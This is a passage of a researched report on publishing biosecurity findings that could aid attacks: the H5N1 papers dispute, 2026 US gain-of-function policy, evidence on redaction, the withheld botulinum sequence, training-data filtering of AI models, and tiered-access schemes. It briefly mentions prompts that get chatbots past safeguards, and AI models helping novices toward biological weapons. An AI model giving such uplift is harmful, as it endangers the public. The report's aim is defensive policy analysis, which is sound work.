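The Dutch government could do more than advise, because European Union rules require a licence to export goods and knowledge that could help someone make weapons. It decided that these rules covered Fouchier's manuscript, since sending it to an American journal meant sending it abroad. Fouchier objected that this amounted to asking the state for permission to publish. He at first threatened to go ahead without a licence, but applied for one in April 2012 and received it within days.

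Erasmus went to court anyway to contest the licence requirement. The export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and the medical centre argued that its work qualified. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish this kind of paper.

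The dispute ended with the paper published and the legal question unresolved. It showed how unevenly the rules applied. Two teams had done similar work with money from the same American agency, but only the Rotterdam team needed a government's permission to send its paper to a journal.

### Reviewing a paper after the experiment

By the time NSABB met, researchers had already made the virus and described it at a conference, and referees and editors had copies of the manuscripts. The board said in its findings, as it had before, that such problems should be identified early in the research, not when a paper is ready to publish. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the oversight framework NSABB proposed in 2007 was still waiting for an official response when the H5N1 papers arrived more than four years later.

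The government released a review policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board's March meeting began. In 2013 the health department went further for H5N1 by setting conditions for funding experiments like these. According to Epstein, who works at RAND, one was that scientists expected to share the results widely. Another was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature, since otherwise the danger would exist only because the laboratory had created it. Under the sharing condition, a funder that can foresee that the results will be too dangerous to publish shouldn't pay for the experiment.

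Review at the funding stage works only when the funder can foresee the results. Scientists for Science, a group that included both Fouchier and Kawaoka, argued in 2014 that research of this kind often produces unexpected findings, which makes it difficult to weigh the risks and benefits beforehand. The Australian mouse virus of 2001 supports their argument. Some hazardous papers will therefore always reach editors without warning, and those editors will need someone to consult. In 2012 the H5N1 editors could consult the board, which read the papers, forced the authors to clarify them, and obtained a public explanation of why the work had been done. This had some value even though the redaction the board asked for never happened.

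No known attack has drawn on either paper in the 14 years since. This is only weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated, though it is often taken to show that they were. If the risk was small to begin with, the papers could have doubled it and there would almost certainly still have been no attack. To illustrate with invented figures, if the yearly chance of such an attack were one in 1,000 without the papers and two in 1,000 with them, the chance of 14 years without one would be 98.6 per cent and 97.2 per cent respectively.

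The case also can't settle whether redaction works, because nobody tried it. The details never went to a list of approved laboratories, so there is no way to know whether the list would have leaked, whether specialists would have reconstructed the missing parts, or how much surveillance would have suffered. The scientists who withheld a toxin's genetic sequence in 2013 did try something similar. The published H5N1 papers were revised versions of the ones the board had objected to, and how much they had changed is unknown, so they don't prove that full publication is safe.

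### US oversight in 2026

American rules have changed several times since. In July 2014, after a run of accidents at government laboratories, officials dismissed 11 of NSABB's 23 members by email (Begley and Morgan, 2014). Two of the 11 told Reuters they had no warning. That October the government stopped paying for some flu and coronavirus experiments until it had a new policy, which came in 2017. A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement. The government missed the order's deadlines, as Reason (2025) noted, and did not publish the new policy until 20 July 2026.

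The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all earlier policies. It bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Before an agency can fund work that might turn out to be of this kind, a new independent review body must make a recommendation. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The H5N1 experiments would very probably have fallen under the ban or the review, because they were federally funded and were designed to produce two of the listed outcomes. The policy also restricts federally funded research abroad, so an American agency would have to be satisfied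 with Dutch oversight before funding a laboratory in the Netherlands.

The policy has much less to offer an editor. If a journal asks, authors have to describe their precautions and the status of their review. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for such papers, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. For research that has gone through the new review body, the plan for limiting risks may include telling a journal before submitting the manuscript. The policy now counts information hazards among the harms that can make research too dangerous to fund, which is new and could matter. But it doesn't provide a way to decide what to cut from a finished paper, or the controlled way of sharing sensitive details that NSABB called critical in 2012, so an editor with two such manuscripts today would still have to make up the procedure.

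The policy mostly exempts research done entirely on a computer, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. It applies once someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory. A group of agencies is to monitor developments in the overlap between AI and biology. The ban also doesn't cover work that uses no federal money, though institutions that receive federal money for other projects have to report that work, and the administration is considering further rules.

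Not all scientists who wanted tighter control have welcomed this policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks agencies could apply it too loosely or too harshly, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' society that hosted Fouchier's February panel, objected that the broad definitions would hinder responses to future outbreaks.

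It is still uncertain how the policy will work in practice. It gives agencies 120 days in one place and 180 in another to issue their detailed instructions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota centre that Osterholm directs, gave mid-November as the policy's expected start date. By early December no agency appeared to have published its instructions, and the longer deadline runs to mid-January 2027. NIH projects flagged in 2025 as possibly dangerous remain on hold, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice to researchers at the University of California, San Francisco.

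## Whether withholding details lowers the risk

The H5N1 dispute did not settle whether redaction makes anyone safer. Other evidence is mostly indirect, and whether it supports withholding a detail depends on the kind of detail.

### Four conditions

Leaving out a detail prevents an attack only if someone who wants to cause harm reads the report, doesn't already have the detail, can't easily get it from another source, and would succeed with it but fail without it.

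Each condition that must hold for an omission to prevent an attack lowers the chance that it will. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a malicious person reads the report, a 20 per cent chance that this person lacks the detail and can't find it elsewhere, and a 10 per cent chance that lacking it then stops the attack. The chance that the omission prevents an attack is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

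How much a one in 1,000 chance of preventing an attack matters depends on how many people the attack would harm. If it would make ten people ill, omitting the detail prevents 0.01 illnesses on average, and almost any public benefit justifies printing it. If it would kill 100,000 people, omitting the detail saves 100 lives on average, and few details are worth that much to newspaper readers. Two editors could agree on every probability and still disagree about printing because they have different attacks in mind.

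The answer also depends heavily on the guesses. If each of the three chances is really three times as high, the product is 0.027, or 27 times as large. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a factor of three, so the calculation is more useful for finding which assumption an argument depends on than for producing a number.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people who lack a detail are mostly people it wouldn't help. Suppose half of all malicious readers are skilled. Skilled readers have a 5 per cent chance of lacking the detail and, if they lack it, a 50 per cent chance of failing because of that. Unskilled readers have a 50 per cent chance of lacking it, but then only a 1 per cent chance of failing because of that, since they would usually fail anyway. Omitting the detail therefore stops 2.5 per cent of skilled readers and 0.5 per cent of unskilled ones, or 1.5 per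 cent overall. Multiplying the average chances, 27.5 and 25.5 per cent, gives 7 per cent, nearly five times the correct figure.

Leaving out details can be useful even if it only delays an attack, as with Bakerlee and Alexanian's invented weapon design. The delay helps most when somebody uses it to build a defence.

### Evidence from suicide reporting

Researchers can't test whether withholding details lowers the risk of biological attacks, but they can study what happens after newspapers describe how somebody died by suicide. Across 14 studies taken together, the number of suicides rose by about 13 per cent in the month or so after reports of a celebrity's suicide. In 11 studies, when the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30 per cent. Some survivors of serious attempts have also told researchers that media reports influenced their choice of method.

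When a much-loved celebrity dies by suicide, the death gets more coverage but also causes more grief, so some of the extra suicides that follow might have happened with less reporting. Grief explains less well why suicides by the reported method rose, since people could copy the method only if they knew what it was. The effect also seems to depend on prominence. For general reporting about suicide, each additional article was associated with a rise in suicides of only 0.2 per cent, although most of those studies looked only a day or so ahead.

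The World Health Organization first published advice for journalists on reporting suicide in 2000, and now issues it with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. In the 2023 version, the two organizations ask journalists to leave out the method and location, and not to lead the news with suicide stories or repeat them unduly. They also ask journalists to say where people can get help and to report how others have coped with a crisis.

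Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, combined 15 studies from 11 countries to see whether guidelines on reporting suicide work. After the guidelines came out, stories were about a third more likely to leave out the method. Only three studies counted deaths, and together they found 3 per cent fewer suicides, with a plausible range from 16 per cent fewer to 11 per cent more. All 15 studies compared the years before and after the guidelines, so other changes over the same period could have affected the results. The largest fall in suicides was in Austria, especially in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Some members of the review team had also carried out several of the original studies.

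There is fairly good evidence that describing a method leads to more use of it, and that guidelines make journalists describe methods less often. The guidelines plausibly save lives, but nobody has shown that they do.

The evidence from suicide reporting applies to some biological details much better than others. Most people who copied a celebrity's method could have found out about it before. The coverage was an attention hazard because it brought the method to mind at a bad moment, when little practical difficulty lay between the idea and the act. Someone who reads the name of a pathogen still has nearly all the work to do. The suicide research is therefore a good reason to leave out which agent a chatbot recommended, because naming it draws attention to one possibility over others. It provides almost no evidence on whether leaving out a laboratory step would stop anyone.

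### Instructions without the skill to use them

The history of weapons programmes suggests that learning a missing step often wouldn't be enough to let someone make a biological weapon. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, describes a Soviet anthrax weapon and a Soviet smallpox weapon. A Russian institute designed both and sent detailed instructions and samples to the plants that would make them. Staff at the plants could not produce either weapon until the designers came to help. At a plant in Kazakhstan, it took five years to get the anthrax weapon into production. Even after the visiting scientists had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the instructions to the site took three years of tests, and the result differed from the original.

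These plants had professional staff, state money and unredacted instructions, and that still wasn't enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is that the work also depends on tacit knowledge, which she thinks people often define too narrowly as laboratory tips that could be written down. Individuals may have some of this knowledge without realizing it, while some is shared by a team and lost when the team breaks up.

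She gives more examples in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview about her research with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. One new Soviet institute recruited leading smallpox experts, but they still needed about five years to learn weapons work, with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. American veterans thought they had needed about two decades to know their agents well enough. One former Soviet scientist first told her that terrorists could easily make such a weapon. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage, and each time he thought of something else they would need. By the end he had changed his mind.

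*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) describes research by Kathleen Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the American, Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the organisation of work held these programmes back, because each stage needed different experts who had to cooperate. Marris and colleagues found no mention of tacit knowledge in the influential policy reports they examined. Published experiments can also be hard to repeat. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, a 2011 article, cites interviews about one that was slow and difficult even for virologists who knew the system.

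One reply is that tacit knowledge is becoming less of a barrier. Marris and colleagues quote an article that called synthetic biology "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", because the field aims to make living things easier to engineer. Marris and colleagues doubt that biology is becoming simple so quickly.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give false comfort when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory task and report that the answers were accurate. In their view, models can put into words most of what makes a technical project succeed.

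Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad, and that living organisms are less predictable than chemicals. Even with accurate advice, a beginner still has to carry out the experiment. But her examples come from governments that wanted weapons they could manufacture on a large scale, and a terrorist might be content with much less. The 2025 laboratory trial doesn't settle the argument either, because bad advice from older models may explain much of the beginners' failure.

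If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is mostly right, leaving out a technical detail usually does little to lower the risk, because a lack of written information was never the main obstacle. Her argument also suggests an exception for knowledge that specialists normally gain only at the bench. A clear written account of it could save a reader months and is less likely to exist anywhere else. An editor who has to choose should worry more about practical advice on why a step fails than about the formal description of the step.

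### The botulinum toxin that few could check

A toxin announced without its genetic sequence shows the harm redaction can do. Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, causes paralysis and is the most poisonous substance known. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, and the US government keeps a stockpile in case of an attack. In October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a sick baby had produced a new type, the first in 40 years. None of the antitoxins the team tried had stopped it.

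The journal normally required authors to put genetic sequences in a public database. Arnon's team asked to withhold the new botulinum toxin's sequence until an antitoxin existed, and the editors agreed. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, deputy editor David Hooper saw no negative effects beyond the delay. David Relman, who had been on NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the strategy had merit. He warned that its benefits would be temporary, because such data always get out eventually, and that research would suffer if scientists withheld data casually or often.

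The case for secrecy was reasonable given what the team believed at the time. The sequence was new and unpublished, and the country seemed to have no treatment. But withholding the sequence might not have stopped an attacker. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher at Hannover Medical School, doubted that the sequence would let anyone make a weapon. An attacker who wanted a toxin of this kind also had seven known types to choose from.

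The secrecy hindered other scientists. In NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), Rummel said that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests, which could not identify patients poisoned by the new type. Rummel had repeatedly asked Arnon for the sequence, and Arnon had suggested searching the web for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, could not check whether the type was new.

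Government scientists wanted the bacteria themselves so they could test the stockpiled antitoxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for them in 2011 but did not receive them until January 2014. In September 2012 an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that without a live sample he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences.

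The California department had told journalists that it was withholding the sequence at the request of federal agencies. In April 2014 its director admitted that this was untrue. Federal officials had supported publication and had never recommended secrecy. One of the journal's reviewers had argued that the paper would have little value for medicine or defence without the sequence, and proposed releasing it after a year or two.

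Less than a year after the CDC got the bacteria, it found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) quotes a CDC official who no longer considered it a new threat. In 2013, according to Relman, Arnon's team had believed that the sequence posed "an immediate and unusually serious risk to society". When NPR asked about the criticism in December 2014, the department said it had been cautious because "there was no immediate threat" and so no need to hurry.

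Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence that same month, 14 months after the original papers. The full study of the antitoxin followed in June 2015. Its lead author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP she guessed that the California team got a different result because it had used an older and perhaps weaker antitoxin.

Paul Keim, a former chair of NSABB, approved of the journal's decision to warn the public while leaving out the dangerous part. But he thought other laboratories should have had the bacteria sooner, perhaps before publication, and that Arnon's team could have shared the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. Other researchers had to work out the sequence from scratch.

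Most of the damage came from what happened in private. Full publication would not have given the CDC the live bacteria it was waiting for. The missing sequence did hamper Rummel's diagnostic tests, and either publishing it or sharing it confidentially would have solved that problem. Nobody can show that omitting the sequence stopped an attack.

### When secrecy attracts attention

The secrecy also attracted news coverage. Scientific American ran the headline *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*, with a subheading that mentioned terrorists and bioweapons. A discovery that would have interested a few specialists was presented to the general public as a weapon too dangerous to describe, with the claim that no treatment existed.

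People often want to see what somebody is trying to hide. In 2003 Barbra Streisand sued to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website about California's coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. More than 400,000 people visited the site in the following month.

There is better evidence from China, where the government suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014 during protests in Hong Kong. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users installed software to get round the block. The software also gave them access to sites the government had blocked for years, and some began reading political pages they had shown no interest in before. Roberts has also argued that quieter censorship works much better, because most people won't go to even a little trouble to find something they don't know is missing.

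These cases involve ordinary curiosity, and the hidden material was easy to reach. Readers of a redacted biology paper can't download the missing page, and most would have no use for it. A would-be attacker may not react the same way. Lewis and Bostrom both expect attackers to treat secrecy as a sign of value. This is sensible, but it rests on reasoning about how enemies think. The al-Qaeda memo of 1999 offers some support, although loud warnings caught al-Zawahiri's attention and no one had censored anything.

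It is safer to assume that obvious secrecy has a downside, which is another reason to rewrite a sentence before publication instead of visibly cutting it.

### What AI changes

In 2018, Lewis and colleagues listed obscurity among the possible defences, but they doubted it would keep working as scientific papers became easier to find and read. Scientists can avoid pointing out how someone might misuse a finding, or write in jargon that only other specialists follow. Chatbots can now explain the jargon on request and connect findings from papers that few people have read together. Harvard's Belfer Center concluded in its assessment of AI and biology that the most immediate risk is that language models help people search the literature, follow procedures and make up for some of the knowledge that used to take years of experience.

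AI has made public details easier to find, so leaving one out of another article protects less than it used to. But if a chatbot gives a beginner good help with everything else, a single missing fact is more likely to be what stops that person, so omitting a fact that appears nowhere else may matter more than before.

A chatbot may also guess what a report omits. A correct guess would make the omission useless, while a wrong one, which a beginner might not notice, would waste an attacker's time. Filtering experiments, which remove hazardous material from an AI model's training data, give some idea of how well models can work out information they weren't trained on.

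O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the documents that touched on dual-use biology. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers to biology questions one at a time, but they did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They still lacked the biology knowledge after much more retraining than earlier safeguards had withstood. Evidently they couldn't reconstruct it from the rest of their training text. However, the models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the questions covered harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones.

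The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. A chatbot with a search engine can find such passages itself, so filtering does little to protect facts that a search turns up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the chatbot may then add little, because a person could do the same search. That is true of people who know what to search for, but beginners often don't. Chatbots may help them by finding the right source, which could explain why novices gained no clear advantage from chatbots on the problems where everyone already had the key paper.

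Filtering training data has so far reduced larger models' knowledge more, even though they might be expected to fill in gaps better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, the effect on medical text was like a 7,000-fold cut in computing power. Removing only the relevant words and fragments of words suppressed the models' medical knowledge as well as removing whole documents did, and preserved more of their other knowledge. That is mildly encouraging for editors who prefer cutting a sentence to dropping a story, although the experiment tested models rather than human readers.

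Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Models trained without viral proteins did worse than unfiltered models on tasks involving those proteins, and nearly as well on everything else. In one of the viral tasks, predicting the effects of changes to a viral protein, making the model bigger improved the filtered model only about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered one.

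However, anyone who had the removed sequences could undo the filtering cheaply. Doing so took about $80 of computing even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100 if someone already had suitable text, which may not be the case. Money is therefore no obstacle, and skill is only a partial one. The protection comes from the missing material being hard to get, so filtering is weak for data that anyone can download and much stronger for data that was never public.

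The effect of withholding a detail from a news story also depends on what else is public, because a newspaper can't remove an entire subject from training data as the researchers did. If a technical step already appears in a dozen documents, leaving it out of the thirteenth won't keep it from a chatbot. If the article would be the only public source, omitting the step keeps it out of both search results and the text that future models learn from. If the article included the step, other outlets would probably copy it. A company can filter its own training data afterwards, but not anyone else's.

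### Which details are worth withholding

The case for withholding is strongest for the exact wording of a prompt that got a chatbot past its safeguards, until the company fixes the flaw. Millions of people have access to the chatbot, few of them know the wording, and using the prompt takes no laboratory skill. The chatbot's answers might still be useless to them, but the public loses nothing if journalists give the wording only to the company.

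The case for withholding is also strong for unpublished practical advice on a difficult laboratory step, particularly if a specialist has confirmed that it works and the worst outcome is an epidemic. Past weapons programmes found this kind of advice the hardest to obtain in writing. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing an attack can outweigh the small benefit to readers of including it.

The benefit of withholding the name of the agent or type of attack that a chatbot recommended is less certain. Nobody has shown that naming one leads to a biological attack, and the suicide research concerns acts that need far less preparation. But the Zawahiri memo shows that attention can matter, and most stories about chatbots work just as well without the name, so a reporter loses little by leaving it out as a precaution unless the name is itself the news.

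Withholding a detail does little good when it is in textbooks or turns up in a simple search. It also does little good when the people who most need the detail are defenders who can't get it any other way. This was true of the botulinum sequence once Arnon's team had declined to share it privately. Giving a confidential copy to the laboratories that needed it would have strengthened the case for keeping it out of print.

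The hardest details to judge are new technical findings that a specialist could reconstruct with some effort, such as the methods in the H5N1 papers. Chatbots have probably made this easier, but how often they could fill in details withheld from a paper is unknown and will change with each new model. The filtering experiments tested models trained without a whole subject, whereas a model reading a redacted paper would know almost everything except the withheld details. Until someone measures how often models can supply them, the severity of the worst outcome is a better guide to what to withhold than any estimate of its likelihood.

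## How researchers can publish sensitive findings

Researchers who withhold some details still have to choose how to release the rest, and to whom. Careful authors usually combine several methods that fall between full publication and silence.

### Six ways to release a finding

Delaying publication is the easiest option to arrange because authors can decide on it alone, although a funder, employer or journal may insist on it. It makes sense when something useful will happen in the meantime, such as a repair or a new treatment. Otherwise the authors will face the same choice later, and until then other laboratories cannot use or check the work.

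Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. The discoverer chooses whom to warn and usually agrees on a publication date with them. Without a deadline, a company that has been warned privately has little reason to hurry. The method suits weaknesses that somebody can fix within months.

The authors and the journal's editors must agree to any redaction. Redaction works when the paper can still make its point without the removed material, but it disadvantages readers who need that material to build a defence or check the claim.

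Authors can also publish totals and averages without the individual questions, answers or samples behind them. This suits tests of AI models, because the public needs the scores more than the questions, and a published test soon becomes useless if AI companies train on it. But outsiders then can't judge whether the questions were fair or the marking was right.

Under tiered access, researchers publish their findings openly, and a custodian gives the sensitive data only to applicants approved for its level of sensitivity. This is the most expensive method because somebody has to vet people, store files securely and enforce agreements for as long as the material is dangerous. It is worth the money when many honest scientists need material that an attacker would struggle to produce.

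In a private briefing, researchers share their findings only with officials or companies. The researchers choose whom to tell, but those people decide what to do, and the public may never learn whether anyone acted. A briefing is a good first step, but it is reasonable to stop there only if nobody can fix the problem and even a vague public account would help an attacker.

### The Paraphrase Project

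Microsoft's Paraphrase Project found and helped repair a weakness in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The team combined private briefings, coordinated disclosure, delay and tiered access when it released its findings.

The project began in autumn 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), they took their concern to the leaders of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. They also showed a draft paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government, including Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council. In *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's student newspaper, The Tech,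 Horvitz recalled that McKelvey came to the workshop holding the paper and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

The team then had to decide who else could safely know. Its members reasoned that they could tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This rule makes some sense, because telling such people adds little to what they could already do. But it doesn't account for whether they are trustworthy, so it works best in a small field where people know one another.

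Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's cybersecurity staff, who are used to keeping software flaws secret until the software's makers have fixed them. The team worked in confidence for about ten months. In July 2024 it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA manufacturers, about the weakness and the updated software together. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium's board, recalled that members were grateful the team had kept quiet until it had a solution. Diggans co-wrote the paper, so he was not neutral, but companies would have had good reason to prefer a warning that came with a fix.

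In December 2024, the team posted a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, and left out much of the detail. *Science* rejected the first version it received because, according to The Tech, the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz said on Microsoft's research podcast that the reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld. The journal normally requires authors to put all data and code in the paper or a permanent public repository, although *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025) mentions exceptions for security. The reviewers' complaint was fair, because readers need evidence before they can believe that a weakness existed or that a repair worked.

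The authors had already asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts what to publish, and received contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the information, while others thought the possible harm was too great to share it at all. Tessa Alexanian, another author, said the team made progress by asking what someone might do with each piece of data, and whether publishing it would change the risk. An attacker could already obtain some of the data using free tools, so the final paper contained much more than the preprint.

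The team sorted what remained into three tiers by how much work it might save an attacker. The first holds data that the researchers generated, the second adds their test results, and the third holds their software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss non-profit foundation where Alexanian was technical lead, agreed to look after the material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a non-disclosure promise before they receive anything. IBBIS can release material publicly once the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to stop.

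An endowment is meant to fund tiered access to the sensitive material indefinitely. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, it was modelled on a Stanford University study of AI that has enough money to continue for as long as the university does. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

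Wittmann said that the main screening platforms had repaired the original fault within a week or two and that the team had written its first paper within a month. Working out what to publish, and how, took most of the next two years. That is slow, but the team was inventing a procedure that others can now copy. It also had a short list of companies that could repair the fault and somebody willing to pay for the scheme. Officials had neither advantage in 2012, when they tried to arrange limited access to the H5N1 papers in three months.

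### How well the scheme works

IBBIS assumes that most applicants should get the data, then looks for reasons to refuse. Alexanian expects little trouble for people who have a legitimate purpose and either a recognisable employer or a good explanation for not having one. Those who are refused receive a list of reasons and can reply. This is much fairer than the treatment of Andreas Rummel, who asked for the botulinum sequence and was told to search the web. But the reply goes to the organisation that refused them, and an independent scientist will still have to explain more than a professor.

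Checking someone's affiliation can't reveal their intentions. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would easily have passed such a check. A signed agreement may deter someone like him a little, and it gives investigators a name to start with.

Approved researchers can repeat and extend the work, so the scheme largely answers the journal's objection, but everyone else has to rely on them. Because approved researchers have promised not to disclose the data, one who found a mistake might struggle to prove it in public. A journal could help by giving an independent referee access to the same files and publishing the referee's conclusion.

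A leak could not be undone, whatever agreement the recipient had signed. The tiers limit how much any one recipient could leak, and the main companies had updated their software before the paper came out. Microsoft's accounts describe what happens if the risk falls or IBBIS closes, but not who would warn the companies after a leak. A leak should do less damage as the data age. Diggans pointed out in October 2025 that the project's AI tools were already two years old. He wanted a similar study every six months, since newer tools might expose weaknesses that the updates don't cover.

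Usage figures would answer some of these questions. By early December 2026, 14 months after publication, neither IBBIS nor Microsoft appeared to have published how many people had applied, how long they waited or how many the committee refused. Few applications might mean that scientists can manage without the data or that the form puts them off. Zero refusals might mean that the applicants were honest or that the committee was lenient. IBBIS could publish yearly totals without revealing anything dangerous.

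There is some evidence that the arrangement will last beyond one paper. In July 2026 the same group of researchers withheld the data for a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and again referred requests for them to IBBIS. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was talking to other groups about similar arrangements for their data.

The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), hosted by IBBIS, coordinates warnings but has less secure funding than the organisation that stores the data. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that DNA companies need such a body because a fault in one screening program often affects the others. A researcher who warned only one maker would leave the rest exposed. The consortium has already handled several disclosures, has written data-sharing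 agreements and is setting up a permanent working group. But in a 2026 appeal for up to $539,800, SBRC told donors that its money would last only until the end of the year.

### What an ethics statement is worth

Few authors have a custodian or an endowment. More often, they explain their decision in a short ethics or impact statement near the end of the paper. Zhang and colleagues wrote one for their study of beginners using chatbots.

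The researchers admit that their finding is an attention hazard, because it tells people that a chatbot can make up for missing expertise. They defend publication on a principle they call "informed openness", arguing that hiding the result would obscure a fast-changing risk and delay better rules, training and access controls. They also point out that they left out operational detail and focused on aggregate results.

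The argument suits the study fairly well because governments and AI companies can act on the main result, and nobody can make a pathogen from an average score. But the only alternative to publishing that Zhang and colleagues consider is concealing the findings. In their statement, they don't explain whether they warned the AI companies first, who outside the team judged the hazard, or what they removed.

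Aggregate results can also differ in how much they reveal. Zhang and colleagues report a separate average for each test, so readers can see which broad subjects chatbots helped with most. These subjects are probably too broad for this to be a risk. But an average for a narrow enough subject points to a weakness almost as clearly as an example would, which is why Marshall and colleagues gave one subject a code instead of a name.

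The follow-up screening study from July 2026 uses only two sentences to describe its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and refer readers to IBBIS to apply for access. Any scientist who doubts this description can apply to see the data.

A useful ethics statement names the kind of detail the authors left out, who outside the team read the full version, whom they warned, and what result would have made them hold back. "We omit operational detail" is not enough, because it is also true of many papers that never had any. A statement is only a formality if its authors could paste it unchanged into another paper, or if they wrote it after making every decision. Researchers who filled in forms like RAND's as they worked would have most of this information ready.

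### Proposals to control data and tools

The Paraphrase team had to build its own access scheme for a single paper. Two proposals from early 2026 would create standing rules, one for biological data and one for AI tools trained on it.

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues (2026) ask governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict a narrow set of data about pathogens. They would sort data into five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels, with more controls at each higher level. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, the controls would apply mainly to new data on how viruses' genes affect their behaviour. Most biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions.

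The second proposal is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. It sorts tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could use the safest tools without a check, while users of the riskiest would have to document their projects and work under their institution's supervision. Developers could keep a model on their own computers and let people use it over the internet. They could then see how people used it and keep its safeguards in place, which they can't do once somebody has downloaded a copy.

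In a commentary for NTI, Jaime Yassif argues that trying to withdraw data already on the internet would probably fail and could harm public health work that depends on it. She favors controls on the large datasets that scientists have yet to produce, and the filtering experiments support this approach. She leaves open whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of biology, which would determine how many scientists face extra paperwork.

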